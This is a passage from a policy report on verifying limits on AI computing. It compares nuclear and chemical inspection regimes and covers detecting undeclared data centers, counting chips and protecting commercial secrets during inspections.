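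The wider declaration required by the Additional Protocol can reveal activity before inspectors visit, as it did with South Korea's secret enrichment experiments. About 140 countries have the protocol in force, but it is voluntary, and Brazil, Argentina and Egypt have long declined to join.

A version of the protocol for AI computing would require reports from firms that make AI servers, large transformers and cooling equipment, as well as from data centers. Its lists of reportable equipment would have to be easier to update than the protocol's, because lists of AI hardware would be out of date within a year or two. The protocol's lists date from the 1990s, and Rockwood and colleagues judged that governments were unlikely to agree to update them soon.

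### Iran

The opposition group that exposed Natanz in August 2002 also revealed a heavy water plant at Arak. Inspectors first saw Natanz the following February. American, British and French intelligence services were already watching Fordow when Iran reported it to the IAEA in September 2009, a few days before the leaders of those three countries announced it.

Iran applied the Additional Protocol from December 2003 to February 2006 and again from January 2016 to February 2021, according to the IAEA (2023). After Iran stopped the second time, the agency could no longer monitor the workshops that made centrifuges or say how many centrifuges Iran had.

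Other leads came from documents that Israeli agents stole from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. Israel then publicly identified a second warehouse, in the Turquzabad district, and inspectors who took samples there in 2019 found uranium particles. They found more in 2020 at two other sites, after Iran had denied them access for months. In May 2025 the agency concluded that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material in a structured program that ended in the early 2000s. Establishing this took more than 20 years, and the stolen documents helped.

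On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. Iran suspended cooperation, and the last inspectors left in early July. Some returned in August to undamaged sites. In November 2025 the agency still hadn't been able to check the bombed enrichment plants or Iran's stock of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That stock contains roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

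The war also showed a limit of the chemical system. The air strikes hit a facility at Karaj that Iran had not declared to the OPCW. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 109th Session* (2025), the organization's staff therefore had no mandate to inspect it. A member could have requested a challenge inspection, but none did.

### Syria

Syria joined the CWC in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. OPCW staff raised 26 issues with the declaration, and the government had settled only seven of them by the time it fell in December 2024. For a decade, the staff knew the declaration had gaps but couldn't find what was missing.

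Syria's new government let OPCW teams look for undeclared sites. By March 2026 they had visited 20 locations, at least two of which may have to be declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention. More than 100 locations may have been part of the former government's chemical weapons program.

Even when the authorities cooperated, evidence could disappear before inspectors arrived. In August 2025 former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the Syrian authorities to keep them safe, but security problems delayed its visit until 27 January 2026, and by then they were gone. Officials said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a local scrapyard. Inspectors found parts there that may have come from the cylinders.

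In May 2026 inspectors found a large cache of undeclared weapons, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta* (2026). Syria's corrected declaration, filed in June, added a production facility and two storage facilities, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014.

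The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told its members on 24 November that a team had found equipment in early November that was probably linked to making or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). SNHR reports that 19 of the 26 issues were still open at the end of June.

### Who found what

| Hidden activity | Who exposed it | What inspectors added |
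|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment program, 1991 | Foreign intelligence and inspectors, after a war | Photographs of the equipment |
| North Korea's extra plutonium, 1992 | Inspectors, with American satellite images | Samples that contradicted the declaration |
| Natanz, 2002 | An Iranian opposition group | Confirmation of the plant's purpose |
| Syria's suspected reactor, 2007 | Israeli and American intelligence | Uranium particles from the ruins |
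| Fordow, 2009 | American, British and French intelligence | A check of the building against its design |
| Turquzabad, 2018 | Israeli intelligence | Uranium particles |
| Syria's chemical weapons, 2014 to 2026 | Inspectors found the gaps; former officials and a new government helped them find the weapons | Samples, interviews and a count of what remained |

Intelligence services and insiders usually found the undeclared sites. Inspectors were better at showing that a declaration was false and at proving what a suspicious building had been used for. In North Korea and Syria, they also worked out that something was missing well before they could see it, because the declarations gave them figures to test. This is probably the best argument for a registry of AI data centers, even though a registry can't find hidden sites by itself. A tip about an unlisted data center is also much more useful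 when there is a list to check it against.

The table includes only activity that somebody discovered, so it can't show how often governments succeed in hiding things.

### Seeing a data center from outside

An H100 and its share of the server use about as much electricity as an average American home, so a site with 100,000 chips uses about as much as 100,000 homes, not counting cooling. Almost all of that power becomes heat, which the site has to remove.

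| H100s | Power for the servers | Signs that an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 125 megawatts | A large substation or private power plant, and rows of cooling units |
| 10,000 | 12.5 megawatts | A substation and cooling units, much like an ordinary data center's |
| 1,000 | 1.25 megawatts | Cooling units on a roof |
| 100 | 125 kilowatts | Very little |
| 16 | 20 kilowatts | Nothing; a 200-amp American household supply can carry it |

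Outsiders have already found that one large data center had more equipment than its permit application covered, without inspection powers or the company's help. In 2025 an environmental law group photographed xAI's data center in Memphis from the air and counted 35 gas turbines, although the company had applied for a permit for 15. A thermal camera showed that 33 were hot.

Epoch AI, a research institute, works in a similar way on a larger scale. It estimates the power of AI data centers partly by counting and measuring the cooling equipment in satellite images, and compares the result with permits and company statements. Its database was the best public list of these sites when it was published in November 2025, but Epoch estimated that it covered only about 15% of the world's AI computing power. The rest wasn't necessarily hidden, since Epoch had started with the largest sites, most of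 them American.

Satellite images are much less useful for telling what is inside a building. Bitcoin mines and ordinary cloud data centers also have substations and fans. Someone who wanted to hide 12 megawatts of AI chips could put them in a steelworks that already used ten times as much power. Cooling can be hidden too. Norway's Lefdal data center is in a former mine and cools its machines with water from a fjord, so an analyst would have to rely on its power lines and road traffic.

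Electricity records are a better guide for a national authority. It can ask grid companies for a list of every customer above 1 megawatt and compare the list with its registry, and building inspectors could check the customers it cannot account for. An international body would get these records only through the government it was checking. A site with its own generators might not appear in the records, though it would need gas or diesel.

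### Counting chips from the factory

An authority could use chip sales to search for hidden sites without looking at buildings. It would start with the number of chips produced, subtract those scrapped and those in declared sites, and look for the rest. This is more practical for chips than for chemicals because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips.

The sum needs to be very accurate. If the world had 4 million H100s and the records were wrong by 1%, 40,000 chips could be unaccounted for. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, they would complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in about a month. To rule out one missing cluster of 16 chips, the threshold in the MIRI draft, the records would have to be accurate to four chips in a million.

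Actual records fall far short of this. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 had been H100s in one cluster, they could have finished a 10²⁶-operation training run in just over eight days, though the chips presumably went to many buyers.

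Prosecutors have found some of the routes. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they bought about $390 million worth of servers by lying about where the machines would go. Later that year, American prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips that smugglers had exported or tried to export. The Super Micro case, which involved dummy servers, followed in March 2026.

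These cases show that export controls leave a trail that investigators can follow. They are poor evidence of how much smuggling there is, because police records include only smugglers who made a mistake or were reported. The chip count also fails if a country makes its own chips and keeps the figures secret. Huawei's AI chips, which SMIC makes in China, don't appear in the sales records of Nvidia or TSMC. Inspectors for a treaty between the United States and China would need access to both countries' chip factories.

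### One large site or many small ones

Supporters of a registry have good reason to say that nobody can hide the largest data centers. Even a buried one needs a great deal of power, and intelligence services found Iran's Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain. The more serious worry is that a developer would divide the work among small sites. Scher and Thiergart already expect groups of about 5,000 chips to matter, and a group that size draws only about 6 megawatts.

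Spreading the chips across several sites makes each site harder to find but gives searchers more sites to find. The chances in the second column below are invented.

| How a cheat houses 100,000 chips | Chance of finding each site in a year | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 site | 95% | 95% |
| 20 sites of 5,000 | 20% | 99% |
| 20 sites of 5,000 | 5% | 64% |
| 100 sites of 1,000 | 1% | 63% |

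Splitting into 20 sites helps a cheat only if searchers have less than about a 14% chance of finding each one. Searchers can still find small sites at these odds, and a cheat who was almost certain to be caught with one site would still be more likely than not to be caught with a hundred.

The calculation treats the sites as independent, which could be wrong in either direction. One informer or seized invoice might expose them all, or a good disguise, such as a chain of ordinary-looking commercial data centers, might hide them all. Finding one site of 5,000 chips would also prove much less than finding 100,000 in one place, since the owner could call it a filing mistake and close the site.

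Splitting also has technical drawbacks. Google said it trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers in 2023, but those sites were very large and connected by its own fast network. By the end of 2024, public attempts to train across small groups of chips over the ordinary internet had produced much smaller models, such as INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters. A treaty negotiator should assume that better methods will reduce these drawbacks, and that detection has to work at around 5,000 chips instead of 100,000.

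### How to measure the chance of detection

Nobody knows the true figures for the second column of that table, but researchers could estimate them the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many turn up in a second catch. Similarly, two teams could search one country for data centers separately. Suppose one team, using only satellite images, finds 80 sites above 5,000 chips. The other, using only chip sales and company records, finds 60, of which 48 are also on the first team's list. The estimated total is 80 × 60 ÷ 48 = 100. Together the teams have found 92, so about eight are missing.

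The estimate is too low if the same sites are hard for both teams to find, as deliberately hidden ones would be. It would mainly measure how many data centers a search misses when no one is trying to hide them.

A better test would have analysts search for sites that officials already know about. EU officials could take a random sample of the sites that report under the 500-kilowatt rule, withhold it from a team of analysts, and count how many the team found in three months. As with mock inspections, the team would have to find 29 out of 29 sites to show that searchers miss fewer than one in ten, and the test would need 29 sites in each size range.

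Testing whether searchers can find disguised sites is harder, because 5,000 H100s at $30,000 each would cost $150 million. The organizers could instead use load banks, large electric heaters that engineers use to test power supplies. A few megawatts of heaters inside a warehouse would draw the same power and give off the same heat as a hidden cluster. The host team could bury the cables, vent the heat into a river or hide the load behind a factory's, and the searchers would not know which country, region or month to examine. This would test only the satellite and power searches. To test the search for missing chips, a cooperative manufacturer could remove a few hundred serial numbers from the sales records and see whether auditors noticed.

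Each trial should record whether and when the searchers found the site. A six-month search would be too slow for a site built as fast as xAI's, which could finish a 10²⁶-operation run less than two weeks after opening. The organizers should also count the buildings that searchers wrongly listed, since each would mean an unnecessary visit or accusation. If searchers reliably found sites of 10,000 chips in time but missed most of those with 2,000, negotiators would know how low they could set a threshold without relying on operators' honesty.

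## Protecting trade secrets and state secrets

An operator that declares a site, admits inspectors or shares its power readings gives information to people who could misuse it. Chemical and nuclear companies worried about this too, and negotiators responded with rules on what inspectors may ask for, what a host may hide and what happens after a leak. AI is a harder case because the files that would show whether a data center broke the rules are often the ones its owner most wants to protect.

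### How the OPCW handles company secrets

The main rules for protecting secrets at chemical facilities are in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. Inspectors may ask only for the information they need and may not record anything they see that is unrelated to compliance. A company can keep photographs and plans locked up at its plant. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the following five years.

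The treaty also makes some declarations deliberately vague. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, a site reports its output of unscheduled chemicals as under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or above 10,000 tonnes. A factory that made 1,200 tonnes therefore reports the same range as one that made 9,500. This matters because the OPCW sends the lists to any member that asks, including the governments of a company's foreign competitors. A compute registry could give other governments a similar range and keep exact chip counts for inspectors, who need them for compute accounting.

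The confidentiality policy that the OPCW (2017) revised sorts secrets into three levels:

| Level | Harm from a leak | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a country, a company or the treaty | General reports on inspections |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, facility agreements, unpublished details of a production process |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples and their results, process diagrams, lists of customers |

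The government that supplies a document chooses its confidentiality level, which lasts indefinitely unless that government sets a time limit. The level only determines how carefully people must handle the document. Members are entitled to see one another's declarations at any level, so an American company couldn't keep its declaration from China by having the US government mark it "Highly Protected".

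If a member state alleges a leak, the head of the OPCW must investigate. Former employees who leaked can lose financial benefits, and in serious cases the head can lift their legal immunity so that a national court can try them. The OPCW isn't liable for what its staff disclose, so a company has little chance of compensation.

Disputes between a member and the organization go to a Confidentiality Commission, which has 20 seats, four for each region. It tries mediation first, and its decisions bind only governments that agreed to that in advance. Companies can't bring cases. No real dispute appears to have reached the commission. In *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, Melono (2024) described plans for commissioners to practice on a mock case with help from the Permanent Court of Arbitration.

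The OPCW has had security problems, though the best-known ones did not involve company secrets. In April 2018 Dutch officials caught four Russian intelligence officers near its headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. In 2020 an internal investigation found that two former inspectors had broken confidentiality rules in connection with the inquiry into the chemical attack on Douma. An AI inspectorate would be a more attractive target, so it should leave as much information as possible at the data centers it inspects.

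### The nuclear version

The IAEA's model agreement also requires the agency to protect commercial secrets and limit which of its staff may see them. If a government considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors can study the drawings in that country without taking copies. The government can also ask for a special accounting area around a secret step in a process, so that inspectors measure what goes in and comes out without seeing the step itself.

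Centrifuge plants were a difficult case because the machines' design is a commercial secret that could also help someone make bomb material. In the early 1980s, six countries worked out a compromise with the IAEA and Euratom. Inspectors could make a limited number of unannounced requests each year to enter the centrifuge hall, and the operator had up to two hours to prepare before letting them in.

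The most damaging known leak of centrifuge designs came from an employee of a Dutch contractor, not an inspector. A. Q. Khan, who later led Pakistan's enrichment program, took the designs while working there in the 1970s. A company deciding whether to accept inspections should ask how much they would add to the risk it already runs from its own staff and suppliers.

### What a host may hide

Managed access is the most useful of these tools for a data center. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and admit only one inspector to a given room. The host can also offer "random selective access", in which inspectors choose a set number of buildings to enter. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from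 the doorway.

These rules come from the part of the treaty on challenge inspections, but they also apply to routine visits to plants that make unscheduled chemicals. The UK government warns companies to use them sparingly, since a firm that routinely covers things will look suspicious. British officials also check that the inspectors' computer drives are blank before the team leaves.

The best protection is for chemical samples. A host can insist that inspectors test only for scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products. If a sample contains 40 compounds, including a secret additive, the instrument can compare all 40 with its library of treaty chemicals and display only the matches. If there are none, the inspectors get their answer without learning the company's recipe.

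This works because inspectors can check for the forbidden substance without learning the secret. At a data center, an inspector has to examine the code, the data or the model to find out whether a training run broke the rules, and these are the secrets. The operator could log off every screen, as the chemical rules allow, but would then need another way to show what the chips were doing.

### The American conditions

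The US Senate approved the CWC in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. Several concern secrets:

- No sample collected in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad.
- If a site's owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government must get a criminal search warrant, which requires evidence of probable cause.
- If an owner refuses a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant, which is easier to get.
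- If an OPCW employee deliberately leaks an American company's secrets and causes it losses, the president must ask the organization to lift that person's immunity. If it won't, the United States must withhold half of its annual contribution.

In 1998 Congress also let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security.

BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)* describes the current procedure for challenge inspections. A site has four hours to say whether it consents. If it doesn't consent, BIS helps the Justice Department seek a warrant. Company staff hand any sample to the leader of the American escort team, who passes it to the inspectors.

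The warrant rule is easier to defend than the others, because the treaty lets a host take account of its constitutional limits on searches. But a foreign government relying on a secret source might be unable to give an American judge enough evidence for a warrant. The president's power to refuse an inspection plainly conflicts with the treaty, which gives the accused country no right of refusal. Neither rule has been tested, since no member has requested a challenge inspection.

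The Senate's condition that chemical samples stay in the country is the most informative one for an AI agreement. Given that condition, the Senate is unlikely to allow the Oxford design by Harack and colleagues, in which companies would send models and data to a neutral site for checking. Cankaya's plan keeps the files in the operator's building, which is much closer to what the Senate has accepted.

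### Why chemical firms agreed and drug firms didn't

Western chemical associations supported the treaty in principle from the late 1980s but insisted on protection for business information, according to the Italian research institute IAI. They met regularly with the negotiators in Geneva, and IAI considers these meetings highly useful.

In one of the trial inspections held during the negotiations, an American team visited a chemical plant in West Virginia owned by Akzo, a Dutch company, in 1989. Britain practiced challenge inspections at its own military sites, some of them very sensitive, and found that managed access could protect them. The United States first called for inspections "anywhere, anytime", but in 1991 it joined Britain, Australia and Japan in proposing managed access instead.

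Chemical firms also had a commercial reason to want the treaty. From 2000, it banned members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, and the American industry estimated that it could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States didn't join.

By contrast, the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The American drug industry's trade association opposed routine visits, saying they would put trade secrets at risk. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would endanger business secrets and national security without catching cheats. The negotiations then collapsed.

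The talks failed partly because of the drug companies and partly because the US government wanted to protect its own research on defenses against biological weapons. Negotiators had made good progress on a confidentiality text by early 2000, so the lack of one didn't cause the failure.

A physical difference between chemicals and microbes helps explain the drug industry's resistance. A trace of a chemical may reveal what a company makes, but seldom the temperatures, catalysts and purification steps that make the process profitable. A drug company may depend on a strain of microbe it has spent years improving, and a few living cells on a swab can grow into a complete copy. A model file is more like the strain, since whoever copies it has the whole model. AI developers could therefore react more like drug companies than chemical companies, especially if an agreement offered them nothing comparable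 to access to export markets.

### The trade-off in arms control

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a general explanation for such failures. Arms races are expensive, so rivals would often be better off agreeing to limits. But each side needs enough access to see whether the other is cheating, and that access may reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a war. A deal is possible only if the host can safely give enough access to satisfy the inspecting side.

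Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq's leaders had long complained, with some reason, that the UN inspectors were spies. In 1999 American officials acknowledged to reporters that US intelligence had used the inspection operation to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

The chemical regime mostly fits the theory. The OPCW makes about 200 industrial inspections a year, at sites such as dye factories, where a visit reveals little that would help an invading army. There has never been a challenge inspection of a military base, which could reveal far more. That absence is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because states that suspect a violation have other reasons not to request an inspection.

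Nuclear inspectors are unlikely to find military secrets in countries that have given up nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear-weapon states kept their weapons programs out of inspections.

Rivals can reduce this problem, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under START I. Inspectors had to check how many warheads a missile carried, and the host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. Similarly, an inspector can confirm that 100,000 chips are present without learning what they compute, so Coe and Vaynman's theory gives no strong reason to expect rivals to reject a registry of hardware. Checking what the chips are doing is much more exposed to the trade-off between transparency and security, and Mark Daley applies the trade-off to AI in War on the Rocks for that reason.

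The theory explains less about companies, whose losses from a leak are commercial. The drug industry's objections to the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention would have mattered even among close allies.

### What a thief or saboteur could use

Trained models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but a thief with the model file and enough chips to run it can use the model immediately. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS, which consulted 21 security experts, points out that defenders have one advantage because model files are terabytes in size and nobody can memorize them.

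An inspector with a pocket-sized drive and a connection of 1 gigabyte per second could copy the 2-terabyte model from the earlier example in about 33 minutes. A hidden transmitter sending 1 megabit per second would need 185 days. Strict limits on devices and connections would therefore protect the file well.

Those limits don't protect ideas. An engineer could learn how a company arranges its training run from a short conversation or a glance at a whiteboard, and would remember it afterward. Chemical inspectors pose the same risk, and secrecy agreements are the usual remedy. A five-year agreement covers a long time in AI, where a training method may be out of date in two years.

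A tour could also help a saboteur. Satellites can see where a large data center is, but the position of the one transformer or cooling pump that the whole site depends on may be secret. IAPS also warns that rival governments could measure a machine's electrical or electromagnetic emissions to work out secrets such as encryption keys, or tamper with cables or cooling equipment before installation. Monitoring devices create both risks, because a power meter accurate enough to detect training might pick up other secrets, and any device from a rival could have been tampered with.

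How much risk inspections add depends on how secure data centers already are. In September 2024, no AI company met level three of RAND's five security levels, which Belfield describes as enough to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. A government that can already steal a model over the internet gains little by sending an inspector to steal it. But if companies block the easier ways to steal models, inspections will account for more of the remaining risk.

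### One visit, with covers on

Suppose four inspectors visit a site with 100,000 chips in 20 halls of 5,000. They want to confirm the declaration, and the company wants them to learn nothing else. The arrangement below is an illustration.

| Question | What the company hides | What the inspectors get |
|---|---|---|
| Are the declared chips here? | Screens, labels and the names of jobs | Signed replies from 300 chips that they choose at random |
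| Could the chips work as one cluster? | Switch settings | A count of the cables and switches |
| Is there an undeclared hall? | Guard schedules, security office | A look into every room, from the doorway if necessary |
| Does the power use fit the chip count? | Second-by-second readings | A monthly total from a sealed meter |
| What did the chips compute? | Models, data and code | Nothing, unless the site has an auditing room that can re-run sampled jobs and release only a verdict |

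The rules on devices would have to be stricter than the OPCW's:

1. Inspectors leave phones, watches and laptops outside the halls and carry paper.
2. They bring two identical devices for testing chips. The company chooses one for the visit and takes the other apart to look for hidden parts.
3. A company technician connects the device while the inspectors watch, just as chemical plant staff take the samples.
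4. The company moves work off each server before the test and resets the server afterward, in case the device has planted software.
5. The device stays at the site in a cabinet that both sides seal.
6. The company's camera takes any photographs, and both sides agree which ones the inspectors may keep.

The chip test can leak very little data. If each signed reply is 100 bytes, the 300 replies from one visit total 30 kilobytes. Even if a thief could hide parts of the 2-terabyte model in the replies, extracting the whole file would take about 67 million visits.

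Random selective access would reveal less about the halls but also detect fewer violations. If one of the 20 halls contained something forbidden and the company let inspectors choose four to enter, they would have a 20% chance of picking that hall. With four inspections a year and a fresh choice each time, the chance would rise to 59%, provided that the operator couldn't move the evidence between inspections. Testing chips from every hall is better for finding dummy chips, but inspectors have to enter a hall to notice an extra door.

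The company might also want a say in who inspects it. Under the CWC's verification annex, a government can reject any proposed inspector in advance without giving a reason, but it can't remove someone from the team after learning of a particular inspection. The United States could reject every Chinese inspector, and China every American one, and inspectors from other countries could still do the chip test. But governments can also use this kind of power to weaken inspections. In 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors.

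### Auditors, evaluators and rivals

People who favor inspections can reply that AI companies have already accepted outside access in principle and only need to settle the terms. The White House accord calls for independent auditors, and some leading developers have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried out confidential tests with Anthropic.

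Working with outside evaluators will show companies how much an evaluator needs to see. It is weak evidence that they would admit inspectors from a rival state, for legal as well as political reasons. A company chooses its auditor, signs a contract with it and can sue if the auditor leaks information. OPCW inspectors have much the same personal protection as diplomats, including immunity from arrest. Their papers are also inviolable, and they may send coded messages to headquarters.

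Those privileges protect inspectors from governments that might harass them, but they suit a data center badly because guards who couldn't search inspectors would have to trust that they weren't carrying drives. An AI treaty could keep inspectors' immunity from prosecution for their official work while requiring everyone to pass through a scanner at the door of each hall. Governments would probably accept this rule more readily if it also covered their own officials.

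A stolen model file is worth more to a rival state than to a commercial competitor. A company that used another's model would risk a lawsuit and have to hide that use from its customers. An intelligence agency could run the model in secret for as long as it was useful, without fear of a lawsuit.

It therefore makes sense to have rival or neutral inspectors count hardware with its covers on, and to have domestic evaluators, who can be sued, examine the models. But a rival government would get little assurance from the domestic evaluators unless it could check their work without seeing the models, which Cankaya's auditing rooms are meant to allow.

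### What a trial would have to show

Mock inspections usually measure how often inspectors catch cheating. A trial for secrecy would also have to measure what they learned by accident. One way to do this is to plant secrets:

1. The host company puts a decoy model on its servers and hides 20 invented facts around the site, such as the length of a training run, a planned release date and the location of a vital pump.
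2. One team carries out the inspection. Some of its members have secret orders to steal the decoy and collect the facts.
3. A second team works only from satellite images, permits and other public sources.
4. Engineers from a competing company question both teams and write down everything they can infer.
5. Security specialists use each team's findings to plan an imaginary attack on the site.

If the inspectors recovered nine facts and the outside team recovered eight, the visit would have exposed very little extra about the host. If the inspectors recovered 15, the host could see which extra facts had leaked and cover more the next time. The organizers should repeat the exercise with tighter and looser rules, while the host hides dummy chips or an undeclared hall. According to Coe and Vaynman's theory, a deal is possible only if some set of rules lets inspectors catch cheating while protecting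 the host's secrets. The results would help show whether such rules exist. For the hardware count, the calculations above suggest that they probably do.

Trials alone couldn't show that the model file was safe. If 30 attempts to steal the decoy all failed, the true success rate could still be almost 10% per visit. At that rate, a site with four visits a year would have an 88% chance of losing its model within five years. Even at 1% per visit, the chance would be 18%. A company would want a physical guarantee as well, such as a device that can't store more than a few kilobytes.

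Companies would also have to agree to report real thefts, or nobody could tell whether inspections were making thefts more common. IAPS notes that OpenAI didn't tell the authorities about a significant 2023 breach, because it believed the attacker was acting alone.
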